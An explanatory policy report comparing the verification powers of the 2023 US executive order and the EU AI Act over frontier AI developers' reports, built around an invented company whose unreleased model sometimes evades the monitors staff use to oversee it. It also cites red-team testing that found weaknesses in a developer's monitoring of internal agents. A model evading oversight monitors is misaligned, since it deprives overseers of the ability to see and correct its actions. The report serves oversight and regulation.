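# How authorities can check what frontier AI developers report: the 2023 US executive order, the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

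## What it takes to check a developer's report

A reporting mandate is a legal duty to tell an authority or the public specified facts about an AI model or its risks. Between 2023 and 2025, the US federal government, the European Union, California and New York each set such duties for developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with very large amounts of computing power. California's threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the other thresholds vary. Depending on the law, a developer must describe how it tests for dangerous abilities, notify officials of accidents, or summarize the risks of models that only its own staff use.

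Whether anyone can find out if the developer's account is true is a separate matter, and the laws differ a lot on it. Anything that a law lets an authority do to test a report is a verification power. The four instruments, with their status in late 2026, are these:

- October 2023: President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.
- August 2024: the EU AI Act. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026, the date that Christoph gives in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026).
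- September 2025: California's SB 53, in force since January 2026.
- December 2025: New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027.

### Why an unreleased model is hard to check

When a company sells access to a model, many people test it, whether or not the company wants them to. Customers complain about it, researchers probe it and rivals compare it with their own. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that outsiders get no such evidence when a developer uses its own model inside the company. They have only what the company chooses to disclose, so they can't reliably tell which internal models exist, what those models can do, or whether staff follow the company's published safety rules.

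Testing a released model from the same family is no substitute for testing the internal version, which may be quite different. Kwon and Casper describe companies running in-house "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and giving internal models permissions that no customer gets, such as changing experimental code or launching training runs. Internal models also keep changing. A company could assess a model in January, fine-tune it daily through February and have a substantially different model by March, without making any single change it considered big enough to report.

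To decide whether a law covers a model, officials need to know how much computing power went into it and what the company uses it for. But Kwon and Casper note that officials often can't compel a company to hand over this information until they have established that the law covers the model.

Some developers volunteer figures about their internal use of AI. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" is level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 devised by the research nonprofit Epoch AI. At that level, as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, the model can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), described how Anthropic got the number. The company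 drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude then examined how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI had contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledged that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. The 26% figure may well be right, but outsiders cannot check it because the records, the sample and the rater all belong to Anthropic.

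### The example company

An invented example helps show what each law can do about this. A company had revenue of $20 billion last year. It trained a model with 2×10^26 operations and has not released it, but has used it for six months to write its research code. The company's own tests show that the model sometimes gets around the systems staff use to monitor its actions. But the company states in its report that internal use poses no material risk.

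The company is well above California's thresholds. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, explain that most of SB 53 applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The company has forty times that revenue and used twice that computing power. The evasion is also plausible, since California's legislature specifically told large developers to address the risk that a model circumvents internal oversight.

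The company's report is not clearly false, because the company could argue that the evasions were rare, that they happened only in artificial tests, or that a second layer of monitoring would have caught them. What counts as "material" is a judgment, and a developer that wants to play down a problem will probably do so by judging it generously rather than by inventing facts.

### What a check can establish

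An official who receives this report can try to check whether the company filed it, whether it matches the company's own records, and whether those records match what the model can do. A report can pass one check and fail the next.

Filing is easy to check. The official needs a calendar and a list of the required headings, and the example company passes.

Checking a report against the company's records requires access to those records, which outsiders rarely get for unreleased models. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got such access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR's researchers spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, at the company's invitation. They also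 read a public and a private version of the risk report Anthropic had written in August, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two wordings. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. Both wordings could be honest, but only a reader with both documents could see how they differed.

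That distance mattered for the company's own safety rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the AI systems behind the speed-up were unreleased, so the public could not check this for themselves.

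A report that matches the records perfectly can still mislead if the records are a poor guide to the model. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR objected that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing, and because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

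The example company has a similar problem. Its logs from everyday work contain only the evasions that somebody caught, so someone has to attack the monitors to learn how many they miss. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) mentions one such test. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Someone who only read Anthropic's documents about those systems might never have found them.

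### Six checks, from weakest to strongest

A law can require developers to report, to be truthful and to keep records. It can also empower authorities to demand documents and to inspect or test, and it can require an outside audit. These provisions are listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

A reporting duty alone gives the authority a dated document. Charnock and colleagues argue that disclosures create a record against which others can assess later claims. If the example company reports no material risk in March and has an accident in June, it can't claim that it never took a position. But they also found that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models specifies what information about internal models developers should disclose, so a company has a lot of room to decide what to include.

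A duty to be truthful makes a false statement a violation in itself, even if the company filed on time and nobody was harmed. The duty works best against statements of fact. If the example company had written that its tests found no evasion, the test results alone would prove the violation. Because it wrote "no material risk," a prosecutor would have to show that the company had no reasonable basis for that judgment, which is much harder. In either case, the authority would still have to find out about the test results.

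The records also have to exist when an authority wants to check them. A duty to keep records stops the example company from deleting its test logs after a month or keeping only the summary that went into the report. The duty alone gives officials no information, but it makes the stronger checks possible.

A power to demand documents is the first check that lets the authority compare the report with the company's records. An official could ask the example company for every test of monitoring evasion from the past six months and compare the results with the sentence about material risk. The official needs the underlying results because a summary would only repeat the company's own account. Kwon and Casper point out that officials must know what to request and from whom. An authority won't request test logs for a model it doesn't know exists.

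Documents also contain only what the company chose to measure. Officials with the power to inspect or test can run the model themselves or have experts do it for them. The example company's model works inside a research codebase, with tools and permissions, and an evaluator who can only type questions into a chat window would probably learn little about how it evades monitoring there. The evaluator needs access to the model in its working configuration and to the monitors, as well as the skill to attack both. Other industries have gone further. Kwon and Casper point to US nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data.

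A compulsory outside audit comes last because it doesn't depend on anyone becoming suspicious. An independent organization examines the company at fixed intervals and can find problems that no official would have known to ask about. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines such auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Most outside assessments today don't meet this definition because they rely on public information and public products. Developers that grant more access usually do so through individual contracts, and they can influence the timing and scope of the assessment and the publication of its results.

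METR's work shows what those contracts can look like. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. For the later assessment of research speed, METR saw far more, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduced a statement from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defending the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason to keep the details from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep them from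 an authority that can hold them in confidence.

A law that compels audits can settle in advance who picks the auditor, what the auditor sees and who receives the findings. If it settles these terms badly, the ranking no longer holds. An auditor who reads only the example company's paperwork will learn less about its model than an official who can run it.

### Penalties and whistleblowers

Penalties give a company a reason to comply, but how strong a reason depends on the chance of getting caught. A company that weighs only money will compare what it gains from concealment with the fine multiplied by the probability of detection. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which the example company takes in about every 26 minutes. The EU's general maximum of 3 percent of worldwide turnover would be $600 million. If the authority discovers one false report in ten, the expected fine for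 a single violation is at most $100,000 in California and $60 million in the EU. Better verification powers raise both expected fines even if the maximums stay the same. Real companies also worry about their reputation and their investors, but any damage there also mostly comes after someone has found the problem.

Whistleblower protection improves the odds of finding it. When a model is used only inside the company, employees may be the only people who can contradict the company's account. At the example company, the engineers who ran the monitoring tests know the results, and one of them could tell an official which files to ask for, if the official has the power to demand them. Kwon and Casper caution that this depends on insiders recognizing a problem, understanding that it matters to a regulator, and accepting a risk to their careers despite the legal protection. The law also has to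 cover the employees who notice problems. California's protects those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, the serious events that developers must report. An engineer who only uses the model to write code and notices something odd may not be covered.

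## The 2023 US executive order and the reporting rule that was never finished

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 told the Secretary of Commerce to make developers of very powerful AI models report to the federal government. The mandate relied on a statute from the Korean War that lets the government subpoena records, inspect premises and question people under oath. But the Commerce Department had got only as far as a survey and a proposed rule when President Trump revoked the order.

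### What developers had to report

The order called the models it covered "dual-use foundation models." The text in the Federal Register (2023) defines these as general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. One of the order's three examples of such tasks is evading human control through deception or obfuscation, which is close to what the example company's model does to its monitors.

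Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies developing such a model, or showing an intent to develop one, had to give the government three kinds of information on an ongoing basis:

- Training: any current or planned work on such models, and how the company protects the training process from sophisticated attackers.
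- Weights: who owns and holds the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone needs to run the model), and how the company guards them.
- Tests: the results of red-team testing, in which people attack a model to find its flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company did in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, was to write guidance on red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any such tests they had run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, on using software to influence real or virtual events, and on self-replication. The requirement covered tests that a company "has conducted," so a developer that skipped a test had no result to report.

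The reporting duty didn't depend on release. It began when a company developed a model or showed that it meant to, and the three categories don't mention customers or a launch, so the duty also covered models that only staff used. But the order didn't clearly require developers to explain what they used a model for. Commerce could have argued that using a model to write research code for its successor was one of the "activities related to" developing new models. That reading seems fair, but a company could have contested it.

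The order also required anyone with a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, the example company's model would take about 23 days to train, though in practice it would take longer. These reports gave officials a way to look for models that developers hadn't reported. If a company reported a cluster but no large training run, officials could ask what the cluster was for.

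### The powers behind the order

The legal force came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets presidents direct parts of industry for national defense. Its section 705 is the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, at 50 U.S.C. 4555. It entitles the president to do the following, as far as necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act:

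- obtain information by regulation, subpoena or other means
- require people to keep records and file reports
- inspect books, records, premises and property
- take sworn testimony

An official with the proper authority must first define the inquiry's scope and purpose, and the government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. If someone defies a subpoena, a federal court can order them to comply and punish continued refusal as contempt.

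These powers cover most of the ladder of checks in the previous section, up to inspection. It is less clear that they cover testing, because Section 705 doesn't mention running a machine or a program to see what it does. The government could argue that a model is "property" and that inspecting it means running it, but Congress wrote those words for factories and ledgers, and a developer would have had good reason to challenge that reading in court.

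A person who willfully breaks these requirements faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress raised the maximum fine from $1,000 to $10,000 in 1992. The example company takes in $10,000 about every 16 seconds, so the fine would hardly matter to it, although a prison sentence would matter to its executives.

### The crime of lying to the government

Section 705 sets penalties for failing to do what it requires, but it has no separate offense for false answers. Under a general federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1001, a person who lies to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years. The Justice Department's *Criminal Tax Manual* lists maximum fines of $250,000 for individuals and $500,000 for corporations. The maximum rises to twice what anyone gained or a victim lost, if that is more.

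A prosecutor has to prove that the defendant knowingly and willfully made a false and material statement about a matter within the agency's jurisdiction. A statement is material if it could have influenced an official decision, even if the agency never believed or read it. The example company's phrase "no material risk" uses the word in a different sense. Willfulness is harder to prove. The Justice Department takes the position that the defendant must have known in a general sense that the conduct was unlawful, while some appeals courts only require a deliberate statement that the defendant knew was false.

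The law is otherwise broad. It covers unsworn statements and voluntary ones. One witness can be enough to prove that a statement was false, so an engineer who ran the monitoring tests at the example company could in principle supply the evidence. A company may refuse to answer a demand for information or challenge it in court, but if it lies, it cannot defend itself by arguing that the government had no right to ask.

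To convict someone of concealing a fact, however, prosecutors must show that the person had a legal duty to disclose it. Specific questions are therefore valuable, because it may be legal for a company to leave out monitoring evasion if no official asks about it and no rule requires the company to report it.

The company's sentence about material risk is a judgment, and the manual describes a case that might help a prosecutor challenge it. A contractor's stated price was accurate as a total, but the court treated it as a false statement because the figure came from fraud rather than honest calculation. By analogy, a prosecutor could argue that "no material risk" was false if the company's own assessors had concluded the opposite. Without emails or a witness to show that, the charge would probably fail.

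### The proposed rule of September 2024

To turn the order into a permanent system, Commerce needed a regulation. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and surveys defense-related industries, published a draft on September 11, 2024. The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) describes the process:

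1. Every quarter, a company emails BIS if it is carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or plans one within six months. Large computing clusters trigger the same notice.
2. BIS sends the company questions, and the company has 30 days to answer.
3. If the notice or the answers are incomplete, BIS tells the company, which has 14 days to resubmit. This repeats until the submission is complete.
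4. If BIS needs an answer clarified, it asks again. The company has seven days to reply but can request an extension.
5. A company with no further activity to report confirms this every quarter for seven quarters, and can then stop.

The questions had to cover the order's three kinds of information, plus anything else about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, noted that the questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics, which would have let BIS ask about other subjects too. BIS could have asked about internal use, which the order never mentioned, and changed its questions as the technology changed.

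The rule did not provide for audits or for government or independent testing of models. Its correction step covered only incomplete answers, so a complete but false answer would have passed. BIS could still have used section 705 to subpoena the underlying records, but it would have needed a reason to look. Other agencies have included more in their rules under the same Act. For example, a rule from FEMA, the federal disaster agency, expressly provides for audits, subpoenas and inspections (eCFR).

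The government's testing of frontier models depended on agreements with developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after public release. Not every frontier developer had such an agreement, and the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Because they were tied to public release, they were also of little use for testing models that a company intended to keep internal.

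The public would have seen none of the reports, because BIS promised to treat everything submitted under the rule as confidential. Section 705 bars officials from disclosing confidential information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defense. An official who willfully leaks it faces the same maximum fine and prison term as a company that willfully fails to report. Confidentiality would probably have made it easier for companies to be frank, but it would also have prevented outside researchers from comparing the reports with other evidence and pointing out mistakes. BIS would have had to do all the checking itself.

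### What the government collected

The order gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop the covered models. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) covered the start of this reporting three days later. The survey was in effect a pilot for the rule, which would have excused companies from repeating information they had already given BIS.

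Commerce has not published the answers. In its September 2024 notice, the department did not name the companies that received the survey, or say how many replied or whether BIS checked any reply against other evidence. It estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the reporting thresholds, a wide range for an agency that had surveyed the industry eight months earlier. BIS may have kept the estimate vague to protect confidential answers, or it may not have known the number.

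BIS expected the rule to take all the companies together 5,000 hours of work a year. If 15 companies reported, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly two months of one employee's time. METR needed about eleven weeks to examine one question at one company. The rule would have given the government a regular overview of the industry, which it needed, but not an examination as detailed as METR's.

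### The example company under the rule

If the order had stayed in force and Commerce had finished the rule as proposed, the example company would have had to notify BIS up to six months before starting its training run, because the run is above the threshold. Officials would therefore have learned about the model before it existed.

BIS sends its questions after a company gives notice of a training run, when the company has no test results to share. Once the run is over, the company may have no new activity that counts under the rule. The rule then only requires it to confirm this each quarter, even if staff who use the model every day discover that it gets around their monitors. In the introduction to the rule, BIS wrote about companies reporting updates and changes, so it probably expected to keep hearing about finished models, but the binding text doesn't clearly require this. A company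 of this size would likely be planning another large run anyway, and the notice for that run would open a new round of questions.

BIS now asks whether any model has evaded internal monitoring and requests the results of every test. If the company replies only that internal use poses no material risk, BIS can call the answer incomplete and give the company 14 days to complete it. The company then has to hand over the results, refuse openly or lie. If it denied that the tests found anything, it would be making a false statement of fact. If officials doubted the denial, they could subpoena the logs and question the engineers under oath.

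So BIS could have exposed problems in the company's report, but only if someone there had thought to ask about monitoring. The order's definition of a dangerous model included evasion of oversight, but the list of tests that companies had to report before NIST issued its guidance did not. And if the company's tests were poor, officials would have received an accurate account of poor tests.

### Objections to using the Defense Production Act

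Critics argued that Biden had stretched a law about industrial production to regulate software. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, called parts of the order a significant overreach. It argued that the Act defines "national defense" narrowly and that earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible supply and production crises. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, told Commerce that the Act was an emergency law, unsuited to peacetime purposes with no direct link to defense production.

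Bullock recounts that President George H.W. Bush had already objected to peacetime surveys under section 705 in 1992, when he signed a bill renewing the Defense Production Act. Before the 2024 proposal, the government had mostly used the section for one-off studies of particular industries, including one on artificial intelligence in 1994. Under the proposed rule, it would have collected information indefinitely, for purposes that could change.

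Bullock thought the criticism was reasonable as policy but weak as law. He argued that nothing in the Act limits surveys to a single occasion, and Congress has widened the meaning of "national defense" to include critical infrastructure, energy and homeland security. Presidents of both parties have used the Act well outside military production, for example to supply California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. Commerce added the more traditional argument that the armed forces were starting to build AI models into weapons, intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software, and that the government needed to know whether those models were reliable.

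Commerce had the stronger case on gathering information. Section 705 is broadly worded, and since 2003 it has expressly covered studies of whether industry can support the national defense. The link to defense weakens as the questions move away from anything the military might buy. A question about how a company supervises a model that writes its research code is near the limit of what the section covers, although Commerce could have answered that a model that deceives its developer would be poorly suited to a weapons system.

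Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies with the most at stake, didn't contest the basic idea in their comments on the draft. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly and for more time to answer questions. OpenAI wanted BIS to ask only for standardized information relevant to national security and to limit how it used the answers. Bullock thought that probably only a company subject to the rule would be in a position to sue, so he expected no lawsuit soon. He also expected the reporting requirements to last unless the next administration changed course.

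### After the revocation

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Commerce had not issued a final rule by then, and none followed. The draft rule had cited the order as part of its authority, so the revocation removed the instruction that BIS was carrying out.

The Defense Production Act is still in force, but Congress has to renew it periodically. It was then due to expire on September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's text of a stopgap bill (2026) included a further extension. Trump signed the stopgap on September 2, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, and its general end date is December 11. Even if the Act lapsed, the powers in section 705 would last another two years. A president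 could therefore demand reports from AI developers again without a new law, though the same legal objections would apply.

In June 2026 Trump set up a voluntary system instead by signing Executive Order 14409. It invites developers of models with advanced cyber abilities to let the government examine them for 30 days before wider release, and it forbids agencies to impose licensing or preclearance requirements. Defense One (2026) reported that an earlier version would have asked for 90 days. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part. The system also misses models that a company plans to use only internally, because the review is tied to a release.

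The order gave agencies until August 1 to work out the details. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published the framework, so it was unclear even which models it covered.

Commerce has meanwhile acted forcefully under a different law, ordering Anthropic on June 12, 2026, to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that the order relied on export-control law and applied even to foreign nationals working for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic disabled the models for all users. Two weeks later, Commerce exempted the company's foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Such an order controls who may have access to a model and can disrupt a company's internal use of it, but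 it doesn't give officials a report to check.

In late October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation for a new federal mandate that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The administration has been more skeptical of compulsory disclosure, at least when states require it. An order in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2025) told officials to look for state laws that compel disclosure unconstitutionally.

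For now, the example company has no general duty to report its model or its monitoring tests to the federal government, so it could say nothing. If it chose to tell a federal agency about them, 18 U.S.C. 1001 could still apply to what it said, because that law against lying to the government never depended on Biden's order.

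## The EU AI Act: demanding documents, testing models and fining providers

The EU AI Act lets officials test a developer's model themselves, a power that the US executive order never clearly gave US officials. They can also demand documents, order changes and fine a company for a careless answer. Under Article 88, only the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and it must entrust that work to the AI Office (reproduced in Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*).

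The Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* includes the Act's definition that any reference to the AI Office is a reference to the Commission. The Commission therefore both investigates a company and decides whether to fine it, and the company can then challenge the fine in court.

### What providers must have on file

Under the Act, a provider is a developer that places a model on the EU market. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act as amended by July 2026, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation must describe how the provider trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. The provider does not have to share it until the AI Office or a national authority asks for it. Providers must also publish a summary of their training content, adopt a copyright policy and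 give information about the model to companies that build products on it.

The Act adds duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk." Systemic risk is roughly a risk specific to the most capable models that can spread at scale and harm, for example, public health, safety or fundamental rights, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* gives the threshold as 10^25 operations, which is a tenth of California's. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold that have an equivalent impact. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will.

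Providers of these models must:

- test them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, and document those tests
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that come from developing the model
- keep track of serious incidents and report them
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack

Under the US order, a company that skipped a test simply had no result to report. The EU AI Act's *Article 55*, as copied on the legal website RGPD, by contrast requires providers to test their models in a way that reflects the state of the art. A provider that skips the testing or does it badly therefore breaks the law, even if it describes its tests accurately.

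### Asking for documents

The European Commission usually starts enforcement by talking to providers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice. It held them for a year before its enforcement powers began and plans to continue them. The Act also allows, but does not require, the AI Office to open a "structured dialogue" before formally requesting information, access or corrective measures.

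The European Commission can next make a formal request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act, asking a provider for the documentation it must keep and any other information needed to assess whether it is complying. The Commission doesn't need a complaint, an incident or a suspicion first. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If a company's lawyers answer for it, the company remains fully responsible for what they write.

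Officials can therefore ask for the raw results behind a report and check the report against them. They have to explain why they need the results to assess compliance, which shouldn't be difficult if the report concerns systemic risk.

A provider must answer a request for information, and the Commission can fine it if it doesn't. In practice the Commission may ask a second time before the company risks a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information." The title is a little confusing because companies may decline to answer a "simple" request about certain AI systems, meaning the products built on models, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use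 Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Article 91, which covers the models themselves, contains no such option.

Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act don't give the Commission the power to inspect premises or take sworn testimony, which US officials have under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. However, according to Mondaq, the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates AI systems under its exclusive supervision, which include systems that a provider builds on its own model. So the Office could inspect a company's premises to investigate a chatbot built on the company's own model, but if it were investigating only the model, it would have to rely on documents and on access to the model.

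### When the Office may test a model

In an evaluation under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office or experts working for it examine the model itself. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which brings together the EU's member states, but it doesn't need the Board's consent. It does need one of these grounds:

- Compliance: the Office wants to assess whether the provider is meeting its obligations, and the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
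- Systemic risk: the Office wants to investigate EU-wide risks from a model in the systemic-risk category.

The Office has to request documents before evaluating a model only if the purpose is to check compliance. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, and this doesn't require an alert from the scientific panel, a group of experts who advise the Office. Christoph describes such an alert as the second ground for an evaluation, but the Act allows evaluations of systemic risk "in particular following a qualified alert," which makes an alert a typical reason rather than a requirement.

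The difference matters when a provider's paperwork looks complete but officials doubt that it is true. If the Office relied on the compliance ground, the provider could argue that its documents were sufficient and that the Office had no right to go further. The systemic-risk ground doesn't depend on the documents being insufficient, so the Office can request access to the model directly. It would still have to give its reasons, which the provider might challenge.

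The panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission. They serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms, and most work in academia. Article 90 of the Act allows the panel to send the Commission an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert must set out the facts and the reasons. The Commission may then use any of its powers over providers, but isn't obliged to. Recital 163, in the Act's preamble, describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations," so lawmakers apparently expected the Commission to respond.

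Panel members may know little about a model that its developer keeps to itself. The panel can gather information on its own and can ask the Commission to request information from a provider if the panel's work requires it.

Employees and customers can also report providers to the Office. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a whistleblower tool that lets people who work with a provider report problems and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the Commission if they suspect the model's provider of breaking Articles 53 to 55. The general complaints tool does not cover those articles, so outside researchers have no dedicated channel for reporting a suspected breach.

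### What access to a model means

Article 92 lets the Commission request access to a model through APIs, the interfaces that software uses to send queries to it, or through other technical means, "including source code." This wording left the extent of access unclear. An evaluator could learn little about how a model behaves from source code alone, because most of its behavior comes from its weights.

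The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) filled in the details on July 20, 2026. It took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The access that the Commission requests has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, and it can include:

- the model's weights and source code
- the infrastructure on which the model runs
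- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using the model
- every level of access that the provider's own employees have

An evaluator with employee-level access could test the model with the tools and permissions it has in daily use, instead of through a chat window. The rules concern the model and the infrastructure that hosts it, so it is less clear that they also cover the separate programs a company uses to monitor the model. The Commission could argue that evaluating systemic risk makes little sense without these monitors, but the regulation doesn't expressly list them.

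The Commission can also make a provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, where this is needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise the company could see which weaknesses officials were probing and prepare the model for the next evaluation. The provider must meet the deadline in the Commission's decision and must not hinder the evaluation with technical restrictions. If it refuses access, the Commission can fine it.

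The Commission may appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, keep a standing list, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. The experts must keep what they see confidential and maintain security protocols. A provider can object if it thinks an expert isn't independent.

The independence rules could make it harder to find evaluators. The Commission must consider any contracts that an expert has had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Outsiders have mostly gained deep access to frontier models through such contracts, so the most experienced candidates are likely to have had them recently. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude these candidates, but if the Commission applied the test very strictly, it could end up with independent evaluators who have never had deep access to a frontier model.

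### Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw a model

If the Commission finds a problem, it can request measures from the provider "where necessary and appropriate." The European Commission's *Article 93* covers steps to comply with Article 53 and Article 54 (on the EU representatives of foreign providers), steps to reduce a risk, and restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. A provider that ignores a request faces the same maximum fine as for other infringements.

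The Commission can demand steps to reduce a risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The provision on compliance measures doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the duties to test models and manage risks. If the AI Office concludes from a provider's documents alone that its risk assessment is inadequate, the Commission can fine the provider for breaking Article 55, but it would first have to evaluate the model before ordering the provider to reduce the risk.

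A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that it sees no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle investigations by promising to change their conduct. A provider could commit to giving outside testers better access, and officials would secure this without years of litigation. But a vague promise could close the case before anyone has tested the model.

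The implementing regulation also lets the Commission take interim measures when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission can act on preliminary evidence of an infringement, even before it opens formal proceedings. It could, for instance, stop a provider from putting a model on the market.

### Fines for false, incomplete and misleading answers

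The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same cap applies whether a provider breaks the Act's rules for general-purpose models, refuses access to a model, ignores a request for information, or supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information." Christoph puts 3 percent of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

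Christoph also gives a lower maximum fine, 1 percent or €7.5 million, for failing to answer a request or refusing access. The July 2026 text of Article 101 has no lower maximum. Mondaq attributes those figures to Article 99, which covers false information about AI systems. A provider that misleads the Commission about a model therefore risks the full 3 percent.

The Commission has to show that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently," so it doesn't have to prove that anyone lied. If a company misreported its test results because it didn't check them, that could be enough. This standard is much lower than the one in the American law against false statements. The EU wording also covers answers that are accurate sentence by sentence but leave out the tests that mattered.

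Article 101 is ambiguous about whether the Commission can fine a provider for misleading information in a report sent without a formal request. The article mentions misleading information right after it mentions requests under Article 91, so a provider could argue that the penalty only covers answers to those requests. The Commission could reply that the text contains no such limit. It can also avoid the dispute by putting the same question in a formal request. The provider then has to repeat its claim under threat of a fine, correct it, or refuse to answer.

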